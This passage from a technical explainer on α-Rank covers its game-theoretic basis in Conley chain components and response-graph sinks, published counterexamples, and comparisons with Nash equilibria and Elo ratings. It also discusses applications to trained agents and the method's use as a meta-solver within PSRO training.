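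Suppose Alice simulates the dynamics on a computer that makes small rounding errors, and Bob chooses the errors. Each error can be at most ε in size, and errors must be at least a time T apart, so that Bob can't steer the simulation wherever he likes with rapid nudges. A point is chain recurrent if Bob can bring the simulation back to it however small ε is and however large T is. Two such points belong to the same chain component if he can take the simulation from each to the other, again for every ε and T.

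In two-player matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, the populations circle around the mixed equilibrium. Small nudges can move them from one loop to the next, so all the points form a single chain component. A coordination game, where two players want to make the same choice, has five chain components, which are the four pure profiles and the mixed equilibrium. At each of these points, the populations stay unchanged under the dynamics.

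Conley proved that every point either belongs to a chain component or moves towards one. More precisely, one can assign every point a height that falls along any path outside the components and is constant within each component. This height works like the potential function in a potential game, except that the process may end in a cycle or something more complicated instead of an equilibrium.

A sink chain component is one that arbitrarily small nudges can't move the system out of and into another component. In the coordination game, only the two profiles where the players agree are sinks. A small nudge away from either dies out, while one away from the mixed equilibrium grows. The game therefore has two Markov-Conley chains, one for each sink. Omidshafiei and colleagues say five in one passage, but that counts all the chain components.

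The main theorem in the α-Rank paper concerns sink chain components that are asymptotically stable, meaning that populations which start close enough stay close and converge to the component. Under the replicator dynamics, there are finitely many of these components, and each contains at least one Markov-Conley chain. Each Markov-Conley chain lies in exactly one chain component.

The proof first shows that a stable component must contain a pure profile. After a change of variables, the replicator dynamics preserve volume in the region where every strategy is in use. Populations that all converged to a set inside that region would occupy a shrinking volume, so a stable set must include points where some strategy is unused. The dynamics never reintroduce an unused strategy, so the same argument applies to the smaller game without it, and then again until each player has only one strategy left.

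From a pure profile, Bob can follow any arrow. If the switch raises the player's payoff, he introduces a tiny share of the better strategy, and the dynamics then increase that share until the switch is complete. If the switch leaves the payoff unchanged, the dynamics don't move any mixture of the two strategies, so he crosses in many small steps. Once the component contains one pure profile, it therefore contains every profile reachable from it along the arrows, including at least one whole sink of the response graph.

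### How well sinks predict learning

This theorem doesn't show that any stable component exists, and it allows one component to contain several sinks. Biggar and Shames (2022) proved in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* that sink chain components always exist under the replicator dynamics, and that each one, stable or not, contains a sink of the response graph.

They also proved that the component includes the sink's "content", which is the set of all mixed profiles that give positive probability only to profiles in the sink. In the three-player matching game, these are the profiles in which two players have fixed choices and the third mixes between the two choices linked by an arrow of the cycle. Biggar and Shames conjectured that each sink chain component contains exactly one sink of the graph. Their stronger conjecture is that the component is exactly that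 sink's content. They noted that a one-to-one match between components and sinks would greatly strengthen the case for α-Rank.

Both conjectures are false. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) constructs a three-player game with two sinks that the replicator dynamics do not keep separate. In the key part of the game, each player has an old strategy and a new one, and everyone earns 1 if an odd number of players use the new one and 0 otherwise. When all three use the old strategy, any one player gains by switching, but after that either of the others would lose by switching too. So in this part of the response graph, no path leads from the profile where everyone uses the old strategy to the one where everyone uses the new one. In the full game, which has a few extra strategies, these two profiles belong to different sinks.

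Under the replicator dynamics, all three populations can change at once. If a share w of each population uses the new strategy, its advantage over the old one is

(1 − w)² − 2w(1 − w) + w² = (1 − 2w)²

The first term is the probability that both of the other players use the old strategy, and the last is the probability that both use the new one. In either case, switching to the new strategy gains 1. The middle term is the probability that the other two players use different strategies, in which case switching loses 1. The total is never negative, so w rises from near 0 towards 1/2 and, after a slight nudge past 1/2, to 1. Any stable set that contains all-old must therefore also contain all-new. α-Rank does not include this route because only one of its populations changes at a time.

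All-old is a local source, Biggar and Papadimitriou's term for a point inside a sink from which nearby populations move away into mixtures that the sink doesn't cover. They proved that the content of a sink with a local source is never an attractor (a minimal set to which all nearby populations converge). They also found two-player counterexamples, but these are harder to construct because arrows always connect a source to a sink in a two-player game.

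The size of payoffs can also matter. Abbadi and colleagues show four games that have the same response graph and differ in a single payoff, but their populations converge to different places. They also found a three-player game, with two strategies per player, in which populations that start close to the content of the only sink drift away from it. This happens under every follow-the-regularized-leader rule, a broad family that includes the replicator dynamics. Under these rules, each player favours the strategies that have earned the most so far, but a penalty keeps the player from changing too abruptly.

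Researchers have found conditions that rule out such failures. One that works for any number of players compares a profile β in the sink with a profile α outside it (here a profile, not the ranking intensity). Abbadi and colleagues add up what each player would gain by moving alone from their strategy in β to their strategy in α:

Φ(β, α) = Σᵢ (uᵢ(αᵢ, β₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(β))

Here uᵢ is player i's payoff, and β₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies in β. If this sum is not positive for any such pair, and no arrow leaves the set, including arrows for ties, then the content of the set is stable and attracts nearby populations under the replicator dynamics. In the three-player matching game, suppose β is HHH. For a move towards THT, player 1 would lose 1 and player 3 would gain 1, so the sum is 0. For a move towards HTH, player 2 would lose 1, so the sum is −1. By symmetry, the same is true at every other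 profile on the cycle, so the condition holds.

For two players, Biggar and Papadimitriou have a related condition that only involves blocks of two strategies per player. It covers all two-player zero-sum games. Their later paper, *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026), proves that a sink that is a simple cycle attracts the replicator dynamics whatever the sizes of the payoffs. Single-profile sinks also attract the dynamics if there are no ties, and they may be common when there are many players. Abbadi and colleagues cite a result on "typical" games with many players and relatively few strategies. Among those with at least one pure equilibrium, the proportion in which every profile has a path of arrows to a pure equilibrium approaches 100% as players are added. However, meta-games of trained agents are not random, so this result may not apply to them.

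Even when a sink matches an attractor, α-Rank's weights may not match the time that learners spend at each profile. In the three-player matching game, α-Rank gives each profile on the cycle a weight of 1/6. But under the replicator dynamics, the average of past play keeps moving around a loop and never settles, as Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer showed in the 1990s. Hakim and colleagues list how α-Rank's weights relate to this time average as an open problem.

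A sink can also include strategies that learners would abandon. Biggar and Papadimitriou describe such a game with two rows and three columns, and the following payoffs are an example.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Middle always earns the column player 1 more than Right, so under the replicator dynamics Right dies out from any starting point where all strategies are in use. But the response graph has an arrow from Up-Left to Up-Right, because Right is better than Left when the row player chooses Up. The arrows lead, directly or through other profiles, from each of the six profiles to every other, so the whole game is one sink. At infinite α, the long-run shares are as follows.

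| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4/28 | 6/28 | 2/28 |
| **Down** | 8/28 | 7/28 | 1/28 |

Right gets 3/28 of the weight, or about 11%, although a rational player would never choose it. A population playing Left can switch to Right because α-Rank compares a mutant only with the current strategy, not with the best alternative.

### Dividing the weight among several sinks

If a game has more than one sink, the response graph doesn't determine how to divide the weight among them. Omidshafiei and colleagues acknowledge that Markov-Conley chains have this selection problem, much as Nash equilibria do, and they solve it by adding noise. With a finite α, the chain occasionally makes a losing switch, so it can move between sinks and has a unique stationary distribution. Muller and colleagues therefore describe α-Rank as unique and free of equilibrium selection issues. The distribution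 is unique for a given kind of noise, but different kinds can give different distributions, as they did for the two friends who prefer Bach.

Suppose two firms each choose between technologies X and Y. Each earns 2 if both choose X, 1 if both choose Y, and 0 if they choose differently. Both matching profiles are sinks, because a firm that switches alone loses 2 from the X profile and 1 from the Y profile. By the fixation formula, a mutant that gains an amount ℓ is e^((m−1)αℓ) times as likely to take over as one that loses ℓ, so for large α the losing mutant's chance is about e^(−(m−1)αℓ).

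The two mismatched profiles mirror each other, so in the long run the chain moves as often from a matching profile to a mismatched one as it moves back. This makes the X profile e^(2(m−1)α) times as likely as either mismatched profile, and the Y profile e^((m−1)α) times as likely. The X profile is therefore e^((m−1)α) times as likely as the Y profile, and its weight approaches 1 as α grows with m fixed.

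OpenSpiel's infinite-α setting instead uses a fixed error probability ε, whatever the sizes of the losses, so each matching profile gets a weight of (1 − ε)/2.

| Type of noise (m = 50) | Both X | Both Y | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation formula, α = 0.01 | 0.423 | 0.259 | 0.318 |
| Fixation formula, α = 0.1 | 0.992 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| Fixation formula, α → ∞ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed error, ε = 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 |
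| Fixed error, ε → 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

With two sinks and a very large α, the fixation formula compares the smallest total payoff loss needed to leave each sink and favours the sink where that loss is larger. A fixed error probability instead favours the sink that takes more losing switches to leave, regardless of the size of the losses. Here, leaving either sink takes one losing switch. Neither rule is obviously right. The fixation formula uses more of the information in the payoff table, but it requires payoffs to be comparable between players, so doubling one player's payoffs can change which sink it favours.

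The fixation formula favors the better outcome for the two firms, but not in every game. In a stag hunt, two hunters earn 4 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts hare earns 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone earns nothing. A hunter who leaves the stag profile therefore loses 1, while one who leaves the hare profile loses 3. This makes the hare profile e^(2(m−1)α) times as likely as the stag profile, or about 18,000 times with α = 0.1 and m = 50, although both hunters would prefer to hunt stag together.

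The chain can also take extremely long to reach these long-run shares. With α = 1 and m = 50, if both firms start with Y, about 3 × 10²¹ mutations occur on average before either population changes. In any realistic period, the firms would stay with whichever technology they first agreed on.

Hakim and colleagues calculate the probability of ending in each sink, given a probability distribution over starting points. Their random walk chooses among gainful switches in proportion to the size of the gain, and crosses ties only when no gainful switch can take it any further. Suppose the two firms are equally likely to start at any of the four profiles. From a mismatched profile, one firm would gain 2 by moving to X and the other would gain 1 by moving to Y, so the probability that they end up with X is 2/3. Overall, the probability of ending up with X is 1/4 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 7/12, and the probability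 of ending up with Y is 5/12.

Hakim and colleagues simulated a noisy version of the replicator dynamics many times from starting points where players mix their strategies. On a laptop, they estimated the distribution over outcomes to within about 1% for fairly large random games. This method avoids the long waits between sinks, but the user has to choose the starting distribution.

In the concert game, all of these methods give each concert half the weight as the noise becomes small, if the starting distribution favours neither concert. The mediator's fair coin toss gives the same distribution. The two outcomes are identical except that the players' roles are exchanged, so no rule that treats the players alike could favour one.

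## What does an α-Rank score say that an equilibrium or an Elo rating does not?

An α-Rank score describes how much populations would use a strategy, but it isn't advice on how to play. A Nash equilibrium can provide such advice, at least in two-player zero-sum games, where it gives each player a mixture of strategies with a guaranteed average payoff. Omidshafiei and colleagues therefore call α-Rank descriptive and Nash equilibrium prescriptive. An Elo rating, the number chess players use to compare their strength, is meant to predict who will win a match.

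### Surviving and playing well

Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors shows how far α-Rank scores and equilibrium weights can differ. A win is worth 1 for Rock, 0.5 for Paper and 0.1 for Scissors. The Nash equilibrium weights are 1/16 for Rock, 5/8 for Paper and 5/16 for Scissors, while α-Rank under strong selection scores each at 1/3. If a player used one of these distributions as a mixed strategy, the opponent would earn the following on average:

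| Opponent's choice | Against the Nash mixture | Against the α-Rank scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0.167 |
| Paper | 0 | 0.133 |
| Scissors | 0 | −0.300 |

No opponent can profit on average against a player who uses the Nash mixture. If the player instead chooses each strategy with probability equal to its α-Rank score, an opponent who always chooses Rock earns an average of 1/6 per game.

The equal scores still accurately describe how the populations behave, since they keep cycling through all three strategies. Scissors takes over a population playing Paper, which it beats narrowly, just as surely as Rock takes over a population playing Scissors, which it beats heavily.

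A mixed equilibrium can describe behaviour poorly. In the concert game, populations that start near the mixed equilibrium usually move away from it, and α-Rank gives the mismatched profiles almost no weight.

A strategy's α-Rank score depends on how well the strategy resists invasion and how often the population arrives at it. Omidshafiei and colleagues interpret the score as resistance to invasion, which covers only the first of these. Suppose four programs play a two-player game in which the better program always wins and every win is worth the same.

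| Program | Beats | α-Rank score | Nash weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C, D | 0.3 | 1/3 |
| B | A, D | 0.4 | 1/3 |
| C | B | 0.2 | 1/3 |
| D | C | 0.1 | 0 |

A and B are equally resistant because each loses to only one of the three possible mutants, and so lasts for three mutations on average. B scores higher because it takes over from A and D, which the population uses a combined 40% of the time, while A takes over from C and D, which the population uses only 30% of the time. Beating a common program therefore raises a score more than beating a rare one. PageRank, which ranks web pages by following links at random, similarly gives more weight to links from pages that are visited often.

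The Nash equilibrium leaves out D, because A does at least as well as D against every program and better against some. α-Rank gives D a score of 0.1 because D can still take over a population that uses C.

### Should a score ignore the size of a win?

At infinite α, the scores depend on who wins each comparison and not on the margin. One argument for ignoring margins is that payoff units are often arbitrary. Doubling the points in a card game doesn't change which programs are good at it, and it doesn't change a ranking that uses only the direction of each payoff difference. Omidshafiei and colleagues list this invariance as a desirable property. Using infinite α also avoids having to choose a finite value. A finite α takes margins into account, but Paper's score in biased Rock-Paper-Scissors then depends heavily on α, and nothing in the game determines which value is right.

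The evolutionary model also provides a reason to ignore margins. If populations have unlimited time and almost never copy a worse strategy, even a small advantage eventually prevails, and its size affects only how long that takes.

The argument against ignoring margins is that they often matter to whoever is using the ranking. Suppose program X wins 99% of its games against each of nine weak programs but only 49% against program Y, and Y wins 51% of its games against everyone. α-Rank gives Y all the weight because nothing beats it. But X's average win rate is 94% and Y's is 51%, so X is the better entry in a tournament against this field. Y is the better choice only if the other entrants will adapt, because they would then all end up using Y, which beats X slightly more often than it loses.

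Nash equilibrium doesn't help with this example, since the only equilibrium is for both players to use Y. It does take margins into account when strategies form a cycle, which is where α-Rank discards the most information. If Scissors' win over Paper shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001, Paper's weight in the equilibrium rises from 5/8 to about 2/3, while its α-Rank score stays at 1/3. If Paper instead beats Scissors by 0.001, it no longer loses to anything, and both methods give it all the weight. That change of 0.002 in one payoff triples Paper's α-Rank score. This sensitivity is a problem when the payoffs are win rates estimated from a limited number of games.

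### Where α-Rank and Nash equilibrium must agree

α-Rank and the Nash equilibrium give positive weight to the same three strategies in biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, but in different amounts. Muller and colleagues proved that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game has at least one Nash equilibrium that uses only strategies with positive scores under the single-population version of α-Rank at infinite α. If every win is also worth the same amount, all of the game's Nash equilibria use only those strategies.

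The proofs depend on the fact that in the single-population version, an arrow connects every pair of strategies, or two opposite arrows if they tie. The response graph therefore has only one sink, and every strategy in it beats every strategy outside it, since otherwise an arrow would lead out of the sink.

We can find the equilibrium described in the first result by removing all the strategies outside the sink and taking any equilibrium of the smaller game. It is still an equilibrium when the other strategies are restored, because a player who switched to one of them would lose to every strategy the opponent might play.

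For games where every win is worth the same, Muller and colleagues compare a strategy s in the sink with a strategy z outside it. z loses to every strategy in the sink, and s beats every strategy outside it, so s does at least as well as z against any opponent. A player therefore has no reason to use z.

The second result holds even if wins are worth different amounts. In a symmetric zero-sum game, any mixture that is part of an equilibrium is also in equilibrium with itself, and every strategy in it earns 0 against it. If such a mixture included strategies from both inside and outside the sink, the outside strategies would earn 0 on average against one another, because one's gain is another's loss, and they would all lose to the strategies in the sink. Their overall average would be below 0, which is a contradiction. A mixture of only outside strategies fails too, because any strategy in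 the sink would beat it.

So in these games, a strategy with an α-Rank score of zero is not part of any equilibrium. But a strategy that is not part of any equilibrium can still have a positive score, as program D does.

### Chicken

This guarantee doesn't extend to general-sum games. Muller and colleagues give the example of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or yield. These are common textbook payoffs for the game.

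| | Dare | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Yield** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

Either driver can gain 1 by switching to daring when both yield, or 2 by switching to yielding when both dare. The response graph has two sinks, each with one driver daring and the other yielding, and α-Rank splits the weight between these two pure equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each driver independently dares with probability 1/3.

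A mediator could also choose at random among the two sinks and the profile where both yield. A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other will yield, and earns 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A driver who hears "yield" knows that the other is equally likely to dare or yield, and expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from disobeying. Neither driver has a reason to disobey, so this is a correlated equilibrium.

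| | Mixed Nash equilibrium | This correlated equilibrium | α-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | 1/9 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the row driver dares | 2/9 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Only the column driver dares | 2/9 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Both yield | 4/9 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Average payoff per driver | 4.67 | 5 | 4.5 |

α-Rank's distribution is a correlated equilibrium here as well, but it has the lowest average payoff of the three. The mediator can get both drivers to yield some of the time because neither knows what the other has heard. In α-Rank's model, a mutant always faces a population that is using one known strategy. If that strategy is to yield, daring pays, so the profile where both yield can't last. Some training methods aim for correlated equilibria instead of α-Rank for reasons like this.

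The methods can agree in general-sum games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and the only correlated equilibrium. α-Rank also gives it all the weight.

### Rankings of trained agents

Omidshafiei and colleagues tested α-Rank on tables of results from several games. The simplest case was a set of seven AlphaGo versions with no cycles among them. α-Rank gave all the weight to the full version, so the other six tied for second place.

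This tie is a weakness of α-Rank as a leaderboard. If one agent beats all the others, the published scores don't show which of the rest are better. OpenSpiel's infinite-α setting, which uses a fixed error probability ε, can recover an order. If A beats B and C, and B beats C, then B and C get tiny scores of about 1.5ε and 0.5ε.

The largest set of agents was 56 versions of AlphaZero, snapshots of one neural network as it learned chess. The payoffs were the win rates between them, and these were the six highest α-Rank scores.

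| Share of training completed | α-Rank score |
|---|---|
| 99.4% | 0.39 |
| 93.9% | 0.22 |
| 98.7% | 0.19 |
| 94.7% | 0.14 |
| 86.4% | 0.05 |
| 88.8% | 0.01 |

The final snapshot ranked first but got less than half the weight, which under strong selection means that at least one other snapshot beat it. The snapshot from 86.4% of the way through training ranked fifth, ahead of later snapshots from 88.8%, 90.3% and 93.3%. More training generally made the program stronger, but not against every earlier version of itself.

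Omidshafiei and colleagues compared these scores with the maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium, which is the equilibrium that spreads its weight most evenly and is always unique in a two-player zero-sum game. They then repeated both calculations for each stage of training, using only the snapshots saved up to that point. Both methods put their weight on recent snapshots, and in both, some older snapshots dropped out and later returned as new opponents appeared. The two methods gave certain snapshots different weights.

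Cycles were much more common among ten agents trained to play two-on-two soccer in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Six survived, with α-Rank scores of 0.42, 0.17, 0.16, 0.14, 0.07 and 0.04. The agents' developers had already identified the top three as the strongest, and α-Rank added the other three. A single population has only one sink, so under strong selection a chain of wins must connect each of the six to every other, and no order from best to worst could agree with all of their results.

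In three-player Kuhn poker, the profile where everyone used strategy 3, the most trained one, ranked second. In a four-player version with 256 profiles, the corresponding profile ranked fifth with a score of 0.06, and the top profile scored only 0.08.

Such thinly spread scores are easier to interpret one player at a time. In the four-player game, the twelve highest-ranked profiles have 60% of the weight. Grouped by the fourth player's strategy, that 60% is made up of 24% for strategy 1, 22% for strategy 2 and 14% for strategy 3. Strategy 1 is only an approximate best response to random play, so the extra training behind strategies 2 and 3 doesn't seem to have helped the fourth player much against these opponents.

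Omidshafiei and colleagues also ranked strategies for two-player Leduc poker, a larger game, using three strategies per player from a run of PSRO. α-Rank gave all of the weight to the profile where both players used the earliest of their three strategies. Tuyls and colleagues had reached the same result with the replicator dynamics, but they had to choose between equilibria by hand.

### What an Elo rating leaves out

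In the Elo system, each player i has a rating Rᵢ, and the predicted probability that i beats j is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

Elo predicts even odds between players with equal ratings and a 75% chance of winning for a player who leads by 191 points. Because the prediction depends only on the difference between two ratings, Elo can't represent a cycle. In ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, all three strategies have the same rating, so Elo predicts even odds between Rock and Paper, even though Paper always wins.

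The four programs in the earlier example have the same problem, though their results are less symmetrical. If every pair plays equally often, the ratings that best fit the results depend only on how many games each program wins. A and B each beat two programs and C and D each beat one, so A and B get the same rating, 191 points above C and D. Elo then predicts that B will beat C 75% of the time, but C always beats B. α-Rank makes no prediction about that match, but it scores B above A and C above D, even though A and B have the same number of wins, as do C and D.

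Omidshafiei and colleagues also mention that adding copies of a weak agent can inflate the Elo ratings of others. In a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors where the favoured strategy wins 90% of the time, all three strategies again have equal ratings. If a second copy of Scissors joins, Rock has two easy opponents and Paper has two difficult ones. Refitting the ratings puts Rock 72 points above Scissors and Paper 72 points below it, although no strategy has become better or worse.

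α-Rank only partly avoids this. With the second copy of Scissors, Rock's score at infinite α rises from 1/3 to 0.4 and Paper's falls to 0.2, because twice as many of the possible mutants now beat Paper. Copies of agents outside the sink have no effect, since the population never returns to them. Nash equilibrium handles copies better: the two versions of Scissors simply share the weight that one had before.

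Unlike α-Rank, Elo predicts results, separates weak agents from very weak ones, and can rate a newcomer after a few games against some of the others. α-Rank needs an estimated payoff for every profile in its table. But Elo requires matches with winners and losers, so it can't be used to score combinations of bidders in an auction or friends choosing a concert, and α-Rank can.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

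Koliou and Vouros (2025), in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, applied α-Rank to agents that cooperate on a graph-colouring problem, where the usual aim is to give connected nodes different colours. The game is dynamic, meaning that each action changes the situation the agents face next, and chance also affects what happens. They defined several styles of play and trained a policy for each with deep reinforcement learning. They then simulated combinations of these policies and ranked them with α-Rank, using their average payoffs.

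Koliou and Vouros wanted to know which combinations of styles would persist when people or programs that developed their habits separately have to work together. α-Rank measures this directly. However, a combination that persists need not be the best one for the group, as in the stag hunt.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison, which covers more than 400 games, including zero-sum, general-sum and multi-player ones. Li and colleagues had a language model write and revise search algorithms that could play many different games. They tested each algorithm against 15 established versions of Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by simulating many continuations. They rejected Elo because algorithms can beat one another in cycles, and they couldn't average raw scores because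 the games' scoring scales were too different.

They instead ranked the 16 algorithms separately within each game, using OpenSpiel's infinite-α setting. A two-player game has 136 pairings, including each algorithm against itself, and they ran at least 100 games for each pairing, swapping seats to keep the comparison fair. An algorithm's score was the total weight of the profiles with it in a given seat, averaged over the seats.

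To combine the games, Li and colleagues treated each ranking as a ballot and used a method called Soft Condorcet Optimization. It gives every algorithm a rating r between 0 and 1,000. Whenever a ballot places algorithm a above algorithm b, the ratings incur a penalty of

1 / (1 + e^(−(rₐ − r_b)/τ))

subtracted from 1, where τ sets how sharply the penalty changes. It is close to 0 if a's rating is well above b's and close to 1 if it is well below. The method chooses the ratings that minimise the total penalty. The table compares the new algorithms, averaged over five independent runs, with PUCT, the search method that AlphaZero uses.

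| Games | New algorithms' rating | PUCT's rating | Games where the new algorithm ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 used in development | 509.34 | 503.92 | 65.2% |
| 19 held back for testing | 509.36 | 503.23 | 62.2% |
| 360 generated from written rules | 508.99 | 499.38 | 70.4% |
| 17 played with trained neural networks | 508.91 | 508.05 | 52.9% |

The new algorithms clearly lead in the first three groups and are about level with PUCT in the fourth. Because the ratings all fall within a narrow band, Li and colleagues also report the percentages in the last column.

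Those percentages are not win rates. An algorithm can rank above another and still lose to it, as B does to C in the four-program example, because α-Rank also counts how both do against the other algorithms. Within a game, winning 51% of matches counts as much as winning 99%, and the ballots then keep only the order of the α-Rank scores, not the gaps between them. The results therefore show that the new algorithms rank higher than PUCT in most games, but not how much better they play.

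## How is α-Rank combined with a best-response oracle in training?

α-Rank can only score the agents in its table, so it can't discover better ones by itself. Muller and colleagues put it inside PSRO, a loop that alternates between scoring agents and training new ones. The scores decide which opponents each new agent trains against, and the new agent then joins the table. PSRO is older than α-Rank, and simply inserting α-Rank into it turned out not to work, so they also changed the rule that decides what counts as a good new agent.

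### The PSRO loop

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced PSRO to fix a problem with the simplest way of training several agents, in which they all learn by trial and error at the same time and each treats the others as part of its surroundings. Agents trained this way can adapt too closely to the particular agents they trained with. The researchers tested this in laser tag, a game in which two agents move around a map and score by hitting each other with light beams. On one map, pairs that had trained together had an average combined score of 20.15 points, while pairs made up of agents from separate runs of the same training program averaged 5.71.

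PSRO keeps the policies it has trained and trains new ones against a mixture of them. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions, so it serves as a strategy in the meta-game. Each player starts with a single policy, usually one that acts at random, and PSRO then repeats three steps.

1. Complete the table. The program simulates games between the players' policies and records the average payoffs for every profile it hasn't yet tried.
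2. Solve it. A meta-solver turns the table into a distribution over the policies, such as a Nash equilibrium.
3. Expand it. For each player, an oracle finds a new policy that does well against the other players' policies, weighted by that distribution, and adds it to the player's set.

In the standard version, the oracle looks for a best response, the policy with the highest average payoff. If the meta-solver gives weight πᵢ to profile sᵢ, player k's best response is the policy σ that maximises

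Σᵢ πᵢ Mᵏ(σ, sᵢ⁻ᵏ)

where sᵢ⁻ᵏ is the other players' part of the profile. Nobody else learns during this step, so the new policy faces a problem that doesn't change as it trains, and any reinforcement learning algorithm for a single agent can be the oracle. Before each practice game, the program draws the other players' policies according to the weights.

The oracle doesn't have to use reinforcement learning. In small games, a program can calculate the exact best response. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does this to compare meta-solvers without the randomness of training. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses large language models to generate the policies.

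The first step takes more computation as the table grows. With three players and ten policies each, the table has 1,000 profiles. Adding one policy per player increases this to 1,331, so the program has to simulate 331 new profiles. At 100 games per profile, the number Muller and colleagues used for poker, one round of the loop takes 33,100 games.

The loop may stop when the oracle finds no new policy, when the players could gain only a little by deviating, or after a fixed number of rounds. The second condition is hard to check in a large game. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Policy Space Response Oracles* that an approximate oracle gives only a lower bound on what a player could gain, because it may miss a better policy.

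### Older methods as special cases

Several earlier training methods are versions of this loop with different meta-solvers. They are easy to compare in ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, with an exact best-response oracle and both players starting with Rock.

| Opponents' weight goes to | Method | Strategies added after Rock |
|---|---|---|
| The newest policy | Iterated best response | Paper, Scissors, Rock, Paper, … |
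| All earlier policies equally | Fictitious play | Paper, Paper, then Paper or Scissors (tied), … |
| A Nash equilibrium of the table | Double oracle | Paper, Scissors, then nothing new |

In iterated best response, each new strategy beats the previous one, but by the fourth round the process returns to where it started and repeats the cycle forever.

Fictitious play responds to the whole history. After Rock and Paper, the opponent is equally likely to play either. Paper then earns 1/2 on average, Scissors earns 0 and Rock loses 1/2, so fictitious play adds Paper a second time. The program must keep repeated strategies as separate copies, because the number of copies records how often each one was the best response. Each strategy's share approaches one third, which is the equilibrium. The method is slow partly because, as Muller and colleagues note, it keeps training against policies already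 known to be poor.

Double oracle, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003, adds each player's best response to an equilibrium of the current table. With only Rock and Paper available, both players choose Paper at the equilibrium, so the oracle adds Scissors. The equilibrium of the full table gives each strategy probability one third. Every strategy earns 0 against that mixture, so neither player can gain by switching and the loop stops. Double oracle needs every strategy in Rock-Paper-Scissors, but in many larger games it finds an equilibrium after adding only a few.

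Training all the agents at once also fits the pattern, if the meta-solver puts all the weight on the opponents' policies still in training. Part of PSRO's contribution was to put these methods in one framework. Bighashdel and colleagues say it generalises double oracle to allow any meta-solver, any kind of oracle, and payoffs estimated by simulation.

Double oracle suits two-player zero-sum games. In other games, the equilibrium it needs in every round can be hard to compute, and there may be several. Lanctot and colleagues also raised the concern that policies trained against one equilibrium can become overspecialised and do poorly against anything that equilibrium leaves out. They therefore used approximate solvers that give every policy at least a small weight. Muller and colleagues instead tried α-Rank as the meta-solver.

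### Five strategies, one of which goes missing

α-Rank can fail when the oracle returns ordinary best responses. One example is a symmetric two-player zero-sum game with five strategies, whose payoffs contain a large number φ and a small number ε. With φ = 10 and ε = 0.1, the row player's payoffs are as follows.

| | A | B | C | D | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −10 | 1 | 10 | −0.1 |
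| **B** | 10 | 0 | −100 | 1 | −0.1 |
| **C** | −1 | 100 | 0 | −10 | −0.1 |
| **D** | −10 | −1 | 10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| **X** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

X beats every other strategy, though only by 0.1, so α-Rank gives it all the weight in the full game. X is also the only Nash equilibrium, which means the two methods agree here.

Suppose training starts with only C, and both players share one set of strategies. The column for C shows what each strategy would earn against it. D earns the most, at 10, so the oracle adds D. D beats C, so α-Rank puts all the weight on D. The best response to D is A, which also earns 10. A beats both C and D, so α-Rank puts all the weight on A. The best response to A is B, which again earns 10. X would also have won in each round, but it would have earned only 0.1.

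The table now contains A, B, C and D. Their wins form the same pattern as those of the four programs in the previous section, so their α-Rank scores are the same too. The scores come from the fact that, in the long run, the population must enter each strategy as often as it leaves. If a, b, c and d are the weights, this gives four equations:

a = c + d (only B replaces A, which replaces C and D)

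b = a + d (only C replaces B, which replaces A and D)

2c = b (A and D both replace C, which replaces B)

2d = c (A and B both replace D, which replaces C)

The weights must add up to 1, so a = 0.3, b = 0.4, c = 0.2 and d = 0.1.

Muller and colleagues print different weights, 1/3 each for A and B and 1/6 each for C and D, which can't be right for their payoff table. With these weights, the flow into D would be 1/6, all from C, but the flow out would be 1/3, split equally between A and B. The weights would be correct if B did not beat D, but in the table B beats D by 1.

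The error doesn't affect their conclusion, because the best response is the same for either set of weights.

| Strategy | Average payoff, corrected weights | Average payoff, printed weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2.8 | −1.5 |
| B | −16.9 | −13.2 |
| C | 38.7 | 31.3 |
| D | −1.4 | −2.0 |
| X | 0.1 | 0.1 |

C has by far the highest payoff because it gets 100 against B, which has a large share of the weight. But C is already in the table, so the oracle adds nothing and training stops without finding X. With the corrected weights, the same thing happens with less extreme numbers, for any φ above about 1.22 if ε is small enough.

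Double oracle would have found X. Starting from C, it also adds D, A and B, but the equilibrium of the resulting four-strategy table gives A a weight of 100/111, B 1/111 and C 10/111. Against that mixture, A, B and C each earn 0 and D loses about 8. X earns 0.1, so it is the best response. At an equilibrium of a symmetric zero-sum game, no strategy in the table can earn more than 0, so a new strategy that earns even slightly more than 0 is a better response than any of them. α-Rank's weights don't guarantee this, so a strategy already in the table, such as C, may earn much more than 0 against them.

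Muller and colleagues found the same failure when each player has a separate population. Their second example starts with both players using C and again passes through D, A and B, after which the best response is still not X.

### Counting wins instead of adding up payoffs

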